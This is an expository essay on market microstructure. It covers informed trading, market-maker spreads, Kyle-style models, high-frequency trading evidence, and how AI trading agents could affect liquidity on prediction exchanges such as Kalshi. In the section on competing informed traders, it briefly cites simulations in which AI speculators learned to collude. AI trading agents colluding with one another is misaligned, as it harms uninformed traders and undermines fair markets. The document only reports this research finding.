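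Biais and colleagues give a formula for a similar case. A trader's order reflects both a private signal and a holding she wants to reduce, and δ is the share of the variation in her demand that comes from the signal. If market makers are indifferent to risk and have no other costs, the price impact of each unit she buys is proportional to δ/(1 − 2δ). Raising δ from 25% to 40% quadruples the impact, and at 45% it is nine times as large as at 25%. Their equilibrium exists only if δ is below one half.

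A separate literature on betting is closer to prediction markets. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, studied a bookmaker who faces some gamblers with better information. The bookmaker's best policy is a square-root rule, under which the ratio of the prices on two contestants is the square root of the ratio of their chances. If one team is four times as likely to win as the other, its price is only twice as high, so longshots look more likely to win than they are. Bartlett and O'Hara, discussing Shin's work, point out that the bookmaker withdraws when there are too many insiders.

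How many insiders are too many depends on what the other gamblers believe. Shin assumed that their beliefs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, regardless of the teams. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, objected that sports bettors usually know something about the sport. In his version, their beliefs are spread evenly within 6 percentage points of the true probability. He chose that figure because it roughly reproduces bookmakers' margins on professional soccer and tennis. He also assumed that each bet costs the bookmaker 2% of the amount bet.

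Under Shin's assumption, the bookmaker makes a good profit even if insiders place 10% of the bets. Under Whelan's, if insiders place 2.5%, the bookmaker profits only on matches where the favorite has more than a 67% chance of winning. At 5%, the favorite needs more than an 85% chance, and at higher insider shares the bookmaker loses money on every match. The insiders are equally well informed in both versions, but Shin's other gamblers badly misjudge the teams' chances and keep betting at terrible odds (those backing a team with a 15% chance lose 62% of their stakes on average), while Whelan's decline to bet at such odds.

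The illustration above gives much the same answer. With U set to 6 cents and an even match, the market closes when the informed share reaches 3.1%, before any costs. Whelan makes the extreme assumption that insiders know the result, but he notes that his figure can also represent a larger group who know less. If 10% of the money came from people who had inside knowledge a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed like everyone else, the bookmaker would be in the same position as if 2.5% came from people who always knew.

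A well-known method estimates insiders' share of betting from the odds alone, which could help show where real markets stand against these thresholds. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, applied it to soccer and tennis and got 3% to 6%, but argues that these estimates mostly reflect bookmakers' margins. The method assumes that bookmakers make no profit, so it treats any margin in the odds as protection against insiders. The bookmaking company Flutter reported a margin of 11.8% on its sportsbook in the UK and Ireland in 2023. For an even contest with no insiders, the method would give an insider share equal to the margin built into the odds. A wide spread is therefore weak evidence of informed trading.

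### What a monopolist can do that competitors cannot

Competition among market makers can close a market, even though it normally benefits customers. *Insider Trading, Liquidity, and the Role of the Monopolist Specialist* (Glosten, 1989) compares competing market makers with a single one. Competing makers expect zero profit on every trade, because rivals would undercut any maker that tried to cover losses on some trades with profits on others. A monopolist can offset losses this way, so its market is more liquid when informed trading is heavy.

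Glosten and Milgrom had made a similar argument about trading over time. A trade today gives the dealer information that makes later trades less risky, but no competing dealer will take a loss to get information that its rivals can infer from the price. They suggest giving the dealer some monopoly power while limiting how wide its spread may be, and remark that the resemblance between this arrangement and exchanges' rules for market makers may not be a coincidence.

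Monopoly alone is not enough. Shin's and Whelan's bookmakers are monopolists, and they still withdraw from a match when even the most profitable odds they could offer would lose money. In those cases the averaging would have to come from somewhere else. The evidence that monopoly helps is theoretical, and a monopolist also charges more whenever informed traders are rare.

Today's prediction exchanges are much closer to the competitive case. On Kalshi, designated firms promise to keep quoting both sides in exchange for lower fees, but thousands of others can undercut them. A market can also keep trading without a monopoly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a 1992 result by Madhavan that collecting orders and matching them all at one price can sustain trade where information is so uneven that a continuous market would shut down.

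Market makers still trade Kalshi's contracts on single companies and people, although Bartlett and O'Hara observe that the standard theory, taken to its conclusion, implies that they would leave. They stay because takers overpay for "yes" by enough to cover their losses to better-informed traders. In the terms used here, enthusiasts who bet on a celebrity's plans have a large U.

### When makers forecast too

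All of this assumes that market makers know less than the best-informed takers. Glosten and Milgrom show that if a dealer knows everything the informed traders know, the bid-ask spread disappears.

In a 2004 study of betting on American football that Bartlett and O'Hara summarise, Levitt found that bookmakers relied on specialists who forecast at least as well as any bettor, and he saw no sign that bettors systematically beat them. Whelan thinks few gamblers can have a better statistical model than a modern bookmaker's, which leaves inside information and bribery as the main ways to know more. Some of this expertise has carried over to Kalshi. Large market makers in stocks, such as Citadel Securities, stayed away during the period that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, partly because they could not hedge their positions. The institutions that came in, above all Susquehanna, had a background in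 sports betting.

AI agents make that kind of forecasting available to small makers. Suppose there is an even match with Whelan's bettors and no costs, and that of every 100 takers, 2 are insiders who know the result, 30 run agents with a 10-cent advantage, and 68 are uninformed. No half-spread lets the maker break even. If the maker runs the same agent on the same public sources, its quotes already contain whatever the takers' agents could find, so those takers have no reason to trade. With only the 2 insiders and 68 uninformed takers left, the market reopens with a half-spread of about 2.2 cents. Prices remain as informative as before about everything public, because the maker puts the forecast directly into its quotes.

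A maker whose forecasts are as accurate as a taker's can still lose money to that taker if the two have different information. Suppose the maker's agent estimates a probability of 50% and the taker's estimates 58%, and the two are equally accurate but make unrelated errors. The best estimate is then about 54%, so a taker who buys from the maker at 52 cents gains 2 cents on average. Identical models reading identical sources would seldom disagree like this, but two agents that have searched different sources will.

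Forecasting is also more expensive for makers than for takers. A taker can research one contract and trade immediately if the price is wrong, but a maker has to research every contract it quotes before it knows whether anyone will trade. Rivals can also copy its quotes without doing the research. On the smallest contracts, where agents probably have the largest advantage, makers may be better off not forecasting, which would again leave them trading against better-informed agents.

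Insiders' secrets are worth as much as before even when makers run the same agents as the takers. In the example where they do, the market worked with 2 insiders in every 100 takers. With 3 insiders, 67 uninformed takers and the same 30 agents not trading, it would close again.

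## What happens to prices and profits as informed traders multiply

In the models where markets close, each additional insider only adds to the market maker's losses. Those models leave out competition between insiders. Two traders who both know that a share is too cheap compete for the same profit, and each one's purchases raise the price for the other. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) provides the standard framework for working out how much this competition matters.

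### One informed trader in the crowd

Kyle's model suits a share better than a binary contract, because it assumes the possible values follow a bell curve. Suppose public information puts a share at $50. Everyone will learn its true value tomorrow, and that value has a standard deviation (σv) of $1, so it falls between $49 and $51 about two-thirds of the time. One trader already knows the value. Uninformed traders place orders at random, and their purchases minus their sales have a standard deviation (σu) of 1,000 shares.

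All traders submit their orders at the same time. The market makers see only the net total, so they can't tell whose orders they are filling, and competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. They raise the price by a fixed amount, the price impact λ, for each share of net buying, and lower it by the same amount for each share of net selling.

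Suppose the share is really worth $52. The informed trader maximizes expected profit by buying enough to move the price, on average, halfway to that value. A smaller order would earn less because it includes fewer shares, and a larger one would earn less because the higher price on every share would outweigh the profit on the extra shares. If λ is 5 cents per 100 shares, the best order is 2,000 shares. The price then averages $51, and the trader expects to make $1 on each share.

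The makers break even only if λ is 5 cents per 100 shares. At that level, the informed trader's orders vary as much as the uninformed ones, so the makers attribute half of any net order to the informed trader. If they see a net purchase of 2,000 shares, they attribute 1,000 to the informed trader, who would buy that many if the share were worth $51. They therefore set the price at $51, which is $50 plus 5 cents for each 100 shares.

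Averaged over all possible values, the informed trader makes $500 and the uninformed traders lose $500. Kyle describes the uninformed orders as camouflage. If those orders doubled, the informed trader would trade twice as much and earn twice as much. Prices would be just as informative as before, with half of the uncertainty about the value still remaining after trading.

### Adding traders who know the same thing

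Now let N traders know the value, each deciding how much to buy without coordinating with the others. Kyle's reasoning still applies, except that each trader now allows for the others' orders. Each one pushes the price 1/(N + 1) of the way to the true value, so together they push it N/(N + 1) of the way. The rest of the solution follows:

- price impact: λ = (σv/σu) × √N/(N + 1)
- share of the uncertainty that trading removes: N/(N + 1)
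- informed traders' combined profit: σvσu × √N/(N + 1)

With σv and σu both set to 1, the impact is 0.50 for one trader, 0.40 for four and about 0.10 for a hundred. The table gives the same results for the $50 share.

| Informed traders | Price impact per 100 shares | Information revealed | Combined profit | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 cents | 50% | $500 | $500 |
| 4 | 4.0 cents | 80% | $400 | $100 |
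| 10 | 2.9 cents | 91% | $287 | $29 |
| 100 | 1.0 cent | 99% | $99 | 99 cents |

Uninformed traders pay the combined profit, so they lose about a fifth as much to a hundred informed traders as to one. The opposite happens in Glosten and Milgrom's model, where doubling the informed share doubled the opening spread. Informed takers in that model can buy only one contract each, and each additional informed taker replaces an uninformed one. In Kyle's model, informed traders can buy as much as they like, and adding more of them doesn't change the uninformed orders.

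Price impact falls because the informed traders' combined order grows. When the share is worth $52, a hundred informed traders buy 20,000 shares in total, ten times as many as one would. The makers then raise their estimate by 10 cents for a net purchase of 1,000 shares, compared with 50 cents when there is one informed trader. A pension fund that buys 1,000 shares for reasons unrelated to their value therefore pays 40 cents a share less.

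If AI agents are copies of a few models reading the same public sources, this benefits everyone except the agents' owners. Better research would not necessarily help the owners. If the agents could discover twice as much as the person they replaced, so that σv was $2, a hundred of them would together take $198 from the uninformed traders, while that person took $500.

But N is the number of competing traders, not the number of copies of a program. One owner running a thousand agents would have them trade as one. Competing owners would also like to act as one trader. Suppose four of them split a lone trader's order for 2,000 shares, each buying 500 and making $500. If the makers don't change their pricing, any one of the four can make $781 by buying 1,250 shares instead, while the other three make only about $312 each. This incentive to buy more usually breaks such arrangements, although AI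 speculators learned to collude in simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025), which Galanis cites.

The result also assumes that the market already had at least one informed trader. In this model, a market with none has no price impact, so uninformed traders lose nothing on average. On a small Kalshi contract that no expert has studied, the first informed agent makes trading more expensive, and the cost stays above zero even with a hundred competing agents.

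### Trading over a whole day

A trader who can place many orders has a reason to trade slowly, because each order reveals some of what the trader knows. Kyle also solved a version with a long series of auctions. As the time between auctions shrinks to zero, a lone informed trader's information enters the price at a steady rate, so half of the uncertainty about the share's value is gone halfway through the day and all of it by the close. Price impact stays constant during the day. In the $50-share example, the trader makes $1,000 on average, twice as much as in a single auction.

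Waiting to trade doesn't work when a rival has the same information, because the rival can trade on it first. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, showed that traders with the same information reveal most of it very quickly. In the limit of continuous trading, they reveal all of it at once, and from then on uninformed traders can buy or sell any amount without moving the price. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, notes that risk-averse traders trade even faster, because they would rather trade now than face an uncertain price later.

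Traders with different information behave quite differently from traders with the same information. In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) give each trader a separate, imperfect signal of the asset's value and vary how similar the signals are. Suppose one agent knows a carmaker's sales in Europe and another knows its sales in China. European sales are 7,000 cars above the public forecast and Chinese sales are 3,000 above it, 10,000 in total. After some trading, the price reflects an estimated total of 9,000, which market makers would divide evenly, 4,500 for each region.

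The price is still too low. But the European agent sees that its region is 2,500 above the market's estimate, so it buys, while the Chinese agent sees that its region is 1,500 below, so it sells. In the model, they trade in proportion to these gaps, and most of their orders cancel out. The market makers see a small net purchase that they can hardly distinguish from random orders.

Each agent also learns more from its rival's trades than the makers do, because it already knows one of the two numbers. Vives describes the result as a waiting game in which each trader holds back and hopes that the other will reveal something.

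Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved this game for continuous trading. Choi and Larsen (2026), in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, have since proved that Foster and Viswanathan's version always has an equilibrium and that it approaches the continuous one as trading becomes more frequent. For two traders, the equation in Choi and Larsen has a simple solution. After a fraction t of the trading period, the share of the uncertainty that remains is

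k / (k − ln(1 − t)), where k = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

The correlation between the two signals, r, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For a single trader who knows both signals, the share is 1 − t. The table shows how much uncertainty remains once the price is known.

| Time elapsed | One trader with both signals | Two traders, correlation 0.9 | Two traders, correlation 0.5 | Two traders, unrelated signals |
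|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 33% | 76% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% | 32% | 59% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 13% | 30% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 17.8% |

When traders' signals are very similar, the result is close to Holden and Subrahmanyam's race, and the price is far more informative than under a lone trader for nearly the whole period. With unrelated signals, the price is never more informative than under a lone trader, and it falls further behind over time. Back and colleagues proved more generally that, from some date onward, prices would have been more accurate if one trader had held all the information.

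Competition between traders with different information does little to reduce uninformed traders' losses either. Over the whole period, uninformed traders lose 92% as much to two traders with unrelated signals as they would to one trader with both. When the signals have a correlation of 0.9, they still lose 73% as much, but the losses depend heavily on when they trade. Someone who trades right at the opening then faces more than four times the price impact they would with a single informed trader, because market makers know the informed traders are racing to use their information.

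Near the end of the period, the remaining private information has to come out in very little time, and Back and colleagues found that the market approaches complete illiquidity. If the traders' signals are unrelated, price impact with a thousandth of the period left is four times its level with a single informed trader. A hedger would do badly by waiting in such a market, whereas in Glosten and Milgrom's model the spread narrows as the price approaches the true value.

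AI agents could produce either pattern. Agents that study official statistics and other public facts are likely to find nearly the same things, and competition among them should push prices quickly towards the truth. Agents whose owners give them separate private data, such as a retailer's sales or a shipping firm's bookings, are closer to the carmaker example and compete less than their number suggests.

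### Paying for the research

A hundred identical traders earn only 99 cents each, and none of them will do research that costs more than it earns. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) turned this into a paradox. In its model, each trader chooses whether to pay for research that predicts part of an asset's return. Traders who don't pay can still learn from the price, because informed buying pushes it up. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from revealing everything the informed traders know.

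Without the randomness, the price reveals everything the informed traders know. Each of them could then stop paying for research and infer the same information from the price, so nobody pays. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and research becomes worth buying again. No stable outcome exists, provided the research is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it. Informed traders can profit from correcting prices only if prices stay somewhat wrong.

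How wrong they stay depends on what the research costs. When some traders pay and others don't, the share of the research findings that reaches the price is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where c is the cost, a is the traders' dislike of risk, and n is the variation in returns that research can predict divided by the variation it can't. If research can predict half the variation, n is 1. Cutting the cost so that ac falls from 0.1 to 0.01 then raises the share from 78% to 98%. Cheap agents should make prices better.

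Kyle's model gives a similar answer if traders keep entering until the profit per trader no longer covers the cost. With σv and σu equal to 1, that profit is 1/(√N(N + 1)). At a cost of 0.1, which is $100 in the $50-share example, or perhaps two hours of an analyst's time, four traders enter and the price reveals 80% of what they know. At a cost of about 0.001, or 99 cents in the same example, a hundred enter and it reveals 99%. At the $8 that FutureSearch's forecaster spent on one question, 24 traders would enter and the price would reveal 96%.

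Entry also ties uninformed traders' losses to the total spent on research. Four informed traders who spend $100 each take $400 from uninformed traders, just enough to cover their research. A hundred who spend 99 cents each take $99. Cheaper research therefore gives uninformed traders better prices and smaller losses. Much of the $99 is wasted, though, because a hundred agents each paid to learn the same thing.

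Prices may not improve this much. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) shows that more capable algorithms can lead traders to analyze public records instead of making private observations, so less private information reaches prices. In an experiment with neural networks trading against each other, wider adoption reduced the benefit of upgrading by 44%, consistent with the fall in profits that the entry model predicts.

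The paradox may also depend on Grossman and Stiglitz's assumption that a trader's willingness to take a given risk doesn't change with wealth. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) argues that under a wider class of rational preferences, prices reveal information imperfectly even with no random trading, so research keeps some value in principle. The argument doesn't establish how much research an actual market would pay for.

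### When the uninformed traders leave

Many informed traders could enter in these examples because uninformed traders kept trading 1,000 shares. Profit per informed trader is proportional to σu, so less uninformed trading supports less research. The next table keeps the cost at 99 cents and reduces the uninformed volume. Its last column shows the uninformed traders' average loss divided by the standard deviation of their net orders.

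| Uninformed volume (σu) | Informed traders who enter | Information revealed | Uninformed loss per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 100 | 99% | 10 cents |
| 100 shares | 21 | 95% | 21 cents |
| 10 shares | 4 | 80% | 40 cents |
| 1 share | 0 | 0% | 0 cents |

The price stays quite accurate until the volume is tiny, because research is cheap. If research cost $100, the last informed trader would leave once the uninformed volume fell below 200 shares. Cheap agents let markets produce useful prices even when they are too small to cover the cost of human research.

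The table shows that liquidity worsens as uninformed traders leave. Informed traders leave too, competition weakens, and the remaining uninformed traders pay more per share, which may drive more of them out. The market can collapse this way even though adding informed traders was harmless by itself.

The process stops in this model once the last informed trader gives up. Market makers then no longer need protection, so trading costs nothing and uninformed traders have a reason to return. Their return makes research worthwhile again. Such a market would have trouble settling down, but it wouldn't stay shut as Glosten and Milgrom's does.

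Grossman and Stiglitz reached a different result. In their model, when uninformed trading becomes less random, just enough informed traders drop out to keep the price exactly as informative as before. Their informed traders limit their trades because they dislike risk, while Kyle's do so to avoid moving the price. The owner of an agent that places small bets on hundreds of contracts takes little risk on any one of them, so Kyle's model is probably the better guide to small prediction markets.

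Grossman and Stiglitz also concluded that markets whose prices reveal a great deal are likely to be thin. When research becomes so cheap that everyone does it, everyone holds the same view, and trade between them dries up. The no-trade theorem applies here because falling research costs lead traders to share the same beliefs. Only people with other reasons to trade, such as hedgers, would keep such a market busy.

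### What the makers are spared

The market makers in Kyle's model have no costs, don't mind risk, never leave, and see the total of everyone's orders before they set a price. Kyle acknowledges that makers must earn something to be drawn into the business, but leaves how they do so outside the model.

The makers also know how many informed traders are competing, and they can lose a lot of money if they get that number wrong. Suppose the makers in the $50-share example expect a hundred competing traders, and so move the price 1 cent per 100 shares of net orders, but the hundred act as one. Because the price moves so little, the group trades five times as much as a lone trader normally would, and the makers lose about $2,400 on average. If they instead price for one trader when a hundred are competing, they gain about $480. Makers who aren't sure how independent the agents are would therefore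 be wise to price as if the agents act as one, and uninformed traders would pay for that caution through larger price moves against them.

Some of these reassuring results do not hold in other models. Lou and Rahi (2021), in *Information, Market Power and Welfare*, studied a market in which uninformed traders help supply the liquidity. These traders bid more cautiously as prices become more informative, and the market stays somewhat illiquid however many of them join. Lee and Kyle (2017), in *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, dropped the random traders and let everyone trade both on information and to hedge. Even with infinitely many traders, their market could not have both fully informative prices and perfect competition.

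*ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) simulates a more realistic setting, an order book in which the informed trader, the market makers and a trader with a large order to fill all learn by trial and error. The learners reproduced Kyle's gradual price discovery when the complexity of their strategies was limited, but departed from it when they had more freedom. When traders and makers had unequal information, the makers exploited the large trader's predictable orders, and in some cases the market broke down. However, even these makers saw the total orders before quoting.

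On Kalshi, makers post their offers before any orders arrive. In Kyle's market, the makers would see that a hundred agents wanted 20,000 shares in total and sell them all at an average of $51.98, losing $396 when the share is worth $52. In an order book where the price rises at the same 1 cent per 100 shares, the agents would buy the first shares at $50 and the last at $51.98, paying an average of $50.99. The makers would lose about $20,200. To survive, they would have to post far smaller quantities at each price, or cancel their offers before the agents reached them.

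## What high-frequency trading did to liquidity

Makers on an order book can protect themselves by canceling an offer before a better-informed trader accepts it, a defense that the makers in Kyle's model do not need. In stock and futures markets, this has become a race between computers to cancel or accept the offer first.

Into the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealing desks handled most trades. High-frequency trading firms have since replaced most of them, and liquidity survived and by most measures improved. These firms typically trade hundreds or thousands of times a day for their own account and hold a position for seconds or minutes, according to Jones's survey *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?*, which the trading firm Citadel funded. By the late 2000s, they had taken over market making on most exchanges, as Aldridge recounts. Economists have measured this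 change in detail, and it is the closest precedent for markets in which AI agents replace people.

### How public news becomes a maker's loss

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* how a market maker can lose money to other traders even when nobody has private information.

Shares of funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trade near New York, and futures on the index trade near Chicago. When the futures price jumps, everyone can see that the funds are worth more too.

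Suppose a share in the fund is worth $50, and ten equally fast firms trade it. One of them, the maker, offers to buy a share at $49.99 and to sell one at $50.01. The futures then rise enough to make the share worth $50.10, so the offer at $50.01 is stale. The maker sends a message to cancel it. At the same instant, each of the other nine firms sends an order to buy at $50.01.

The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. The maker and its rivals see the news at the same time and react equally fast, so that order is a matter of luck. The maker's one cancellation competes with nine orders from its rivals, so it arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, a sniper pays $50.01 for a share worth $50.10 and the maker loses 9 cents.

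The maker recovers these losses from ordinary investors, who pay the half-spread. Suppose 90 investors an hour trade for reasons unrelated to the news, and public news moves the share's value by 10 cents, up or down, ten times an hour. The equilibrium condition is

investors per hour × half-spread = news events per hour × (size of the move − half-spread)

The half-spread s, in cents, solves 90s = 10(10 − s), so s is 1 cent. Investors then pay the maker 90 cents an hour, which equals the total value of the ten races at 9 cents each.

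The spread investors pay covers all ten races, although the maker loses only nine of them on average, because the maker could choose to snipe instead. The maker collects 90 cents an hour, loses 81 and keeps 9. Each sniper wins one race an hour and also makes 9 cents. The maker would earn more by sniping if the spread were narrower, and a sniper would undercut the maker if it were wider.

The formula from Glosten and Milgrom's model gives the same answer. One potential trade in ten comes from someone who knows the share is worth 10 cents above or below the midpoint, so the break-even half-spread is 0.1 × 10 = 1 cent. The maker needs the same half-spread whether takers learned the value from a secret source or a public screen.

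Faster machines do not reduce this cost. If all ten firms halve their reaction times, luck still decides each race and the races are still worth 90 cents an hour. But a firm that doesn't upgrade when the others do will never win a race. Firms therefore keep spending, and new ones keep entering, until their total spending on speed reaches 90 cents an hour. Budish and colleagues blame the rule that exchanges process messages continuously and one by one, and propose frequent auctions instead.

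Slow firms can still make markets. A market maker that always loses the race gives up the full 90 cents an hour to snipers and collects 90 cents an hour from investors, so it breaks even.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data do not show these races. If a sniper's order arrives too late, the exchange rejects it and the order does not appear in the public record. The same happens when a maker tries to cancel an offer that somebody has already taken.

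Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, could see which firms lost races to trade. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of them worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies. The data cover 43 trading days from August to October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

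They counted a race when at least two traders went for the same stock at the same price, on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to be too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. In practice, that usually meant within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A stock's races lasted less than a twentieth of a second per day in total, but they accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

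The table compares the six firms that dominated the races with everyone else. The last two columns show the maker's half-spread minus the price's move against the maker over the next ten seconds, in basis points (hundredths of 1% of the value traded).

| Firms | Races won | Share of sniping | Share of the offers that snipers took | How often makers tried to cancel in a race | Makers' result in races | Makers' result in other trades |
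|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fastest | 82% | 80% | 42% | 35% | −1.70 | +0.35 |
| All others | 18% | 20% | 58% | 8% | −1.93 | +0.15 |

In the model, the maker always tries to cancel a stale offer, but in London, makers outside the top six hardly ever did. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time these makers noticed an offer was stale, the exchange had already notified them that it was gone. Snipers won about 90% of the races. The fastest firms also lost money on offers they left standing, so speed only partly protects a maker.

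Across all firms, makers lost 1.83 basis points on trades in races and gained 0.24 on other trades. Each trade in a race cancelled the gain from nearly eight other trades of the same size, and only about four-fifths of trading happened outside races, so makers lost 0.21 basis points overall. But when Aquilina and colleagues measured price moves over a second or less, makers gained slightly overall. Some of the standing offers probably came from institutions filling large orders. These institutions save the spread by waiting and do not need to profit on each trade.

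The average race was worth only about £2, but race profits totaled 0.42 basis points of all trading, or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating sniping would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They estimate that race profits in stock markets worldwide are around $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race can last.

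The race counts are direct observations. The 17% figure is a calculation that assumes market makers would pass the whole saving on to investors, as they do in the model. The global figure extends nine weeks of London data to every stock market, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### What happened when it rained

Bad weather between Chicago and New York created a natural experiment on trading speed. Microwave links carry prices between the two cities about 30% faster than fiber-optic cable, and in 2011 and 2012 only a small group of trading firms had access to them. When heavy rain or snow disrupted the signal, those firms had to use cable like everyone else.

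Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, compared trading in wet and dry periods. When it rained or snowed, New York prices reacted to Chicago futures two milliseconds later than usual, which is the difference in transmission time between the microwave links and the cable. Without the faster microwave connection, adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%.

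Rain might also change traders' moods or keep them at home. To check for this, an earlier version of the study, *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016), repeated the test using only precipitation in Ohio, which every microwave route crosses but where few financial firms are based. The results held. Trading costs for the futures in Chicago did not change, as expected if news mostly travels from Chicago to New York.

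In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company began selling the latest prices to anyone for a small fee, and its competitors soon did the same. After that, rain no longer affected trading costs in New York. Costs were also lower in the three months after the change than in the three months before, but this is weaker evidence than the rain result because other things may have changed that winter.

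This is more than Budish and colleagues' model predicts. In the model, the half-spread is 1 cent whether the maker is as fast as the snipers or always last, so equalizing speeds should not help investors. One possible explanation is that some makers offer less while rivals have a faster connection, and offer more again when the rivals lose it. Whatever the explanation, the two-millisecond advantage mattered because only some firms had it.

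### Why spreads narrowed anyway

Sniping makes trading more expensive than it would be in a market with fast market makers and no snipers. Investors in the 2000s, however, were moving from a market in which people set the prices.

Until 2003, specialists on the New York Stock Exchange published the best available prices by hand. If a specialist did not update a price, software did so after 30 seconds. The exchange automated the task for all its stocks in stages between January and May of that year. Algorithms could then see price changes at once and respond to them. Electronic messages for the most active stocks rose by about 50%.

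Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, compared stocks that already had automated quotes with stocks that were still waiting for them. This separates the effect of automation from anything that affected the whole market at the time. For large stocks, spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell. An earlier version of the paper (2008) reports that among the largest fifth of companies, the gap between the best buying and selling prices shrank by about a tenth. The quantity on offer at those prices also fell, but by much less.

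Makers earned more per trade even as spreads narrowed, because their losses to better-informed takers fell by more than the spread did. Computers could revise an offer when related prices moved, so takers found fewer outdated offers. Specialists' share of trading fell, so the gains probably went to other makers. Hendershott and colleagues had expected spreads to narrow because algorithms would compete away makers' profits. They suggest that few firms had good algorithms at first, so those firms faced little competition.

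Chi-X, a European exchange, opened in 2007 to compete with established exchanges such as Euronext, and had only 1% to 2% of trading in its first months. Its share jumped above 10% when one high-frequency market maker started trading on both Chi-X and Euronext. Menkveld (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and The New-Market Makers*, found that the firm took part in 64.4% of the trades on Chi-X and 8.1% of those on Euronext. In four out of five of its trades, the firm had posted the offer that another trader accepted.

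An earlier draft, Menkveld (2012), *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*, reports that spreads halved around the time the firm arrived. On an average trade, the firm earned €1.55 from the spread and lost €0.68 as prices moved against its position. That left €0.87 before fixed costs such as software, so the spread more than covered the firm's regular losses to better-informed traders.

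This is a single case, and the timing alone does not prove that the firm caused the fall in spreads. Menkveld also expected its profits to shrink as competitors arrived. The New York evidence is stronger because the stocks still waiting for the change show what would have happened without it. But it comes from 2003, before firms competed over microseconds, and it showed no significant effect on smaller companies' stocks. Hendershott and colleagues could not tell whether the algorithms had done nothing for these stocks or their test was too weak to detect a benefit.

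Newer evidence from Taiwan does cover smaller companies. In 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading, which makes small differences in speed more valuable. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study Aldridge summarizes, found that liquidity and price accuracy improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies and changed little for large ones. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors, who are among the least-informed traders, lost more than before in smaller stocks.

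### Price discovery and the Flash Crash

High-frequency firms seem to have made prices more accurate over short periods. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found that these firms tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. If a large sale pushes a share from $50 to $49.90 without any news, a fast firm is likely to buy, which moves the price back. But if the futures have just fallen, it is likely to sell.

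Hendershott and colleagues also found that, after automation, less information reached prices through trades and more through market makers revising their quotes. Milgrom and Stokey described this kind of price change without trading.

Faster price updates barely help anyone outside the market. In Shkilko and Sokolov's data, the fund's price began to respond about five milliseconds after a trade in Chicago. A lender who checks a company's share price gains nothing if it becomes accurate two milliseconds sooner. Fast traders may also make slower research less profitable, a possibility that Weller (2018) examined.

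The best-known failure of the new system was the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share and futures prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) studied high-frequency firms' trading in S&P 500 futures that day. According to Aldridge's summary, the firms did not start the crash but amplified it as liquidity disappeared.

The behavior of the firm Menkveld studied suggests how makers could have this effect without intending to. The firm ended most days with no shares, and when it had bought more than it wanted, it pushed prices down slightly to attract buyers. On a normal day, this passes shares from a seller to the next buyer. If a very large seller leaves every maker with too many shares at once, they all cut their prices or stop buying, and the next sale moves the price much further. For a few minutes in 2010, the market provided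 neither cheap trading nor accurate prices.

Sudden withdrawals like this seem to be the main new danger from fast market makers. Trading on an average day became cheaper for investors, but makers who hold positions for seconds have little capacity to absorb a long run of sales.

### Where the precedent stops applying

High-frequency trading did not destroy liquidity, partly because market makers automated too and could protect their offers with the same computers, data feeds and cables as the snipers. In London, the fastest snipers were often market makers as well. Two of the top six firms supplied more of the offers in races than they took.

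This defense works when the maker knows that its offer is stale. If the futures have jumped, a simple program can calculate the fund's new value, and the only problem is sending the cancellation in time. An AI agent that reads documents creates a different problem because it can have information that the maker lacks, even though it may take seconds or minutes to decide, far longer than high-frequency traders took in 2015.

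Suppose a court publishes an 80-page ruling that decides whether a contract will pay. An AI agent understands the outcome in a minute, while a market maker without an agent needs 20. For 19 minutes, the agent can buy at the old price. A faster connection would not help the market maker, because it doesn't yet know to cancel its quotes, and its first warning might be the agent's purchases.

The maker can still use its speed to cancel its quotes as soon as it learns that there is a ruling, and read the ruling afterward. Makers can also cancel before scheduled announcements, such as a central bank's decision. But this removes liquidity just when many people want to trade. An exchange with many such contracts could have frequent, short periods without liquidity, even if the makers never lost much money.

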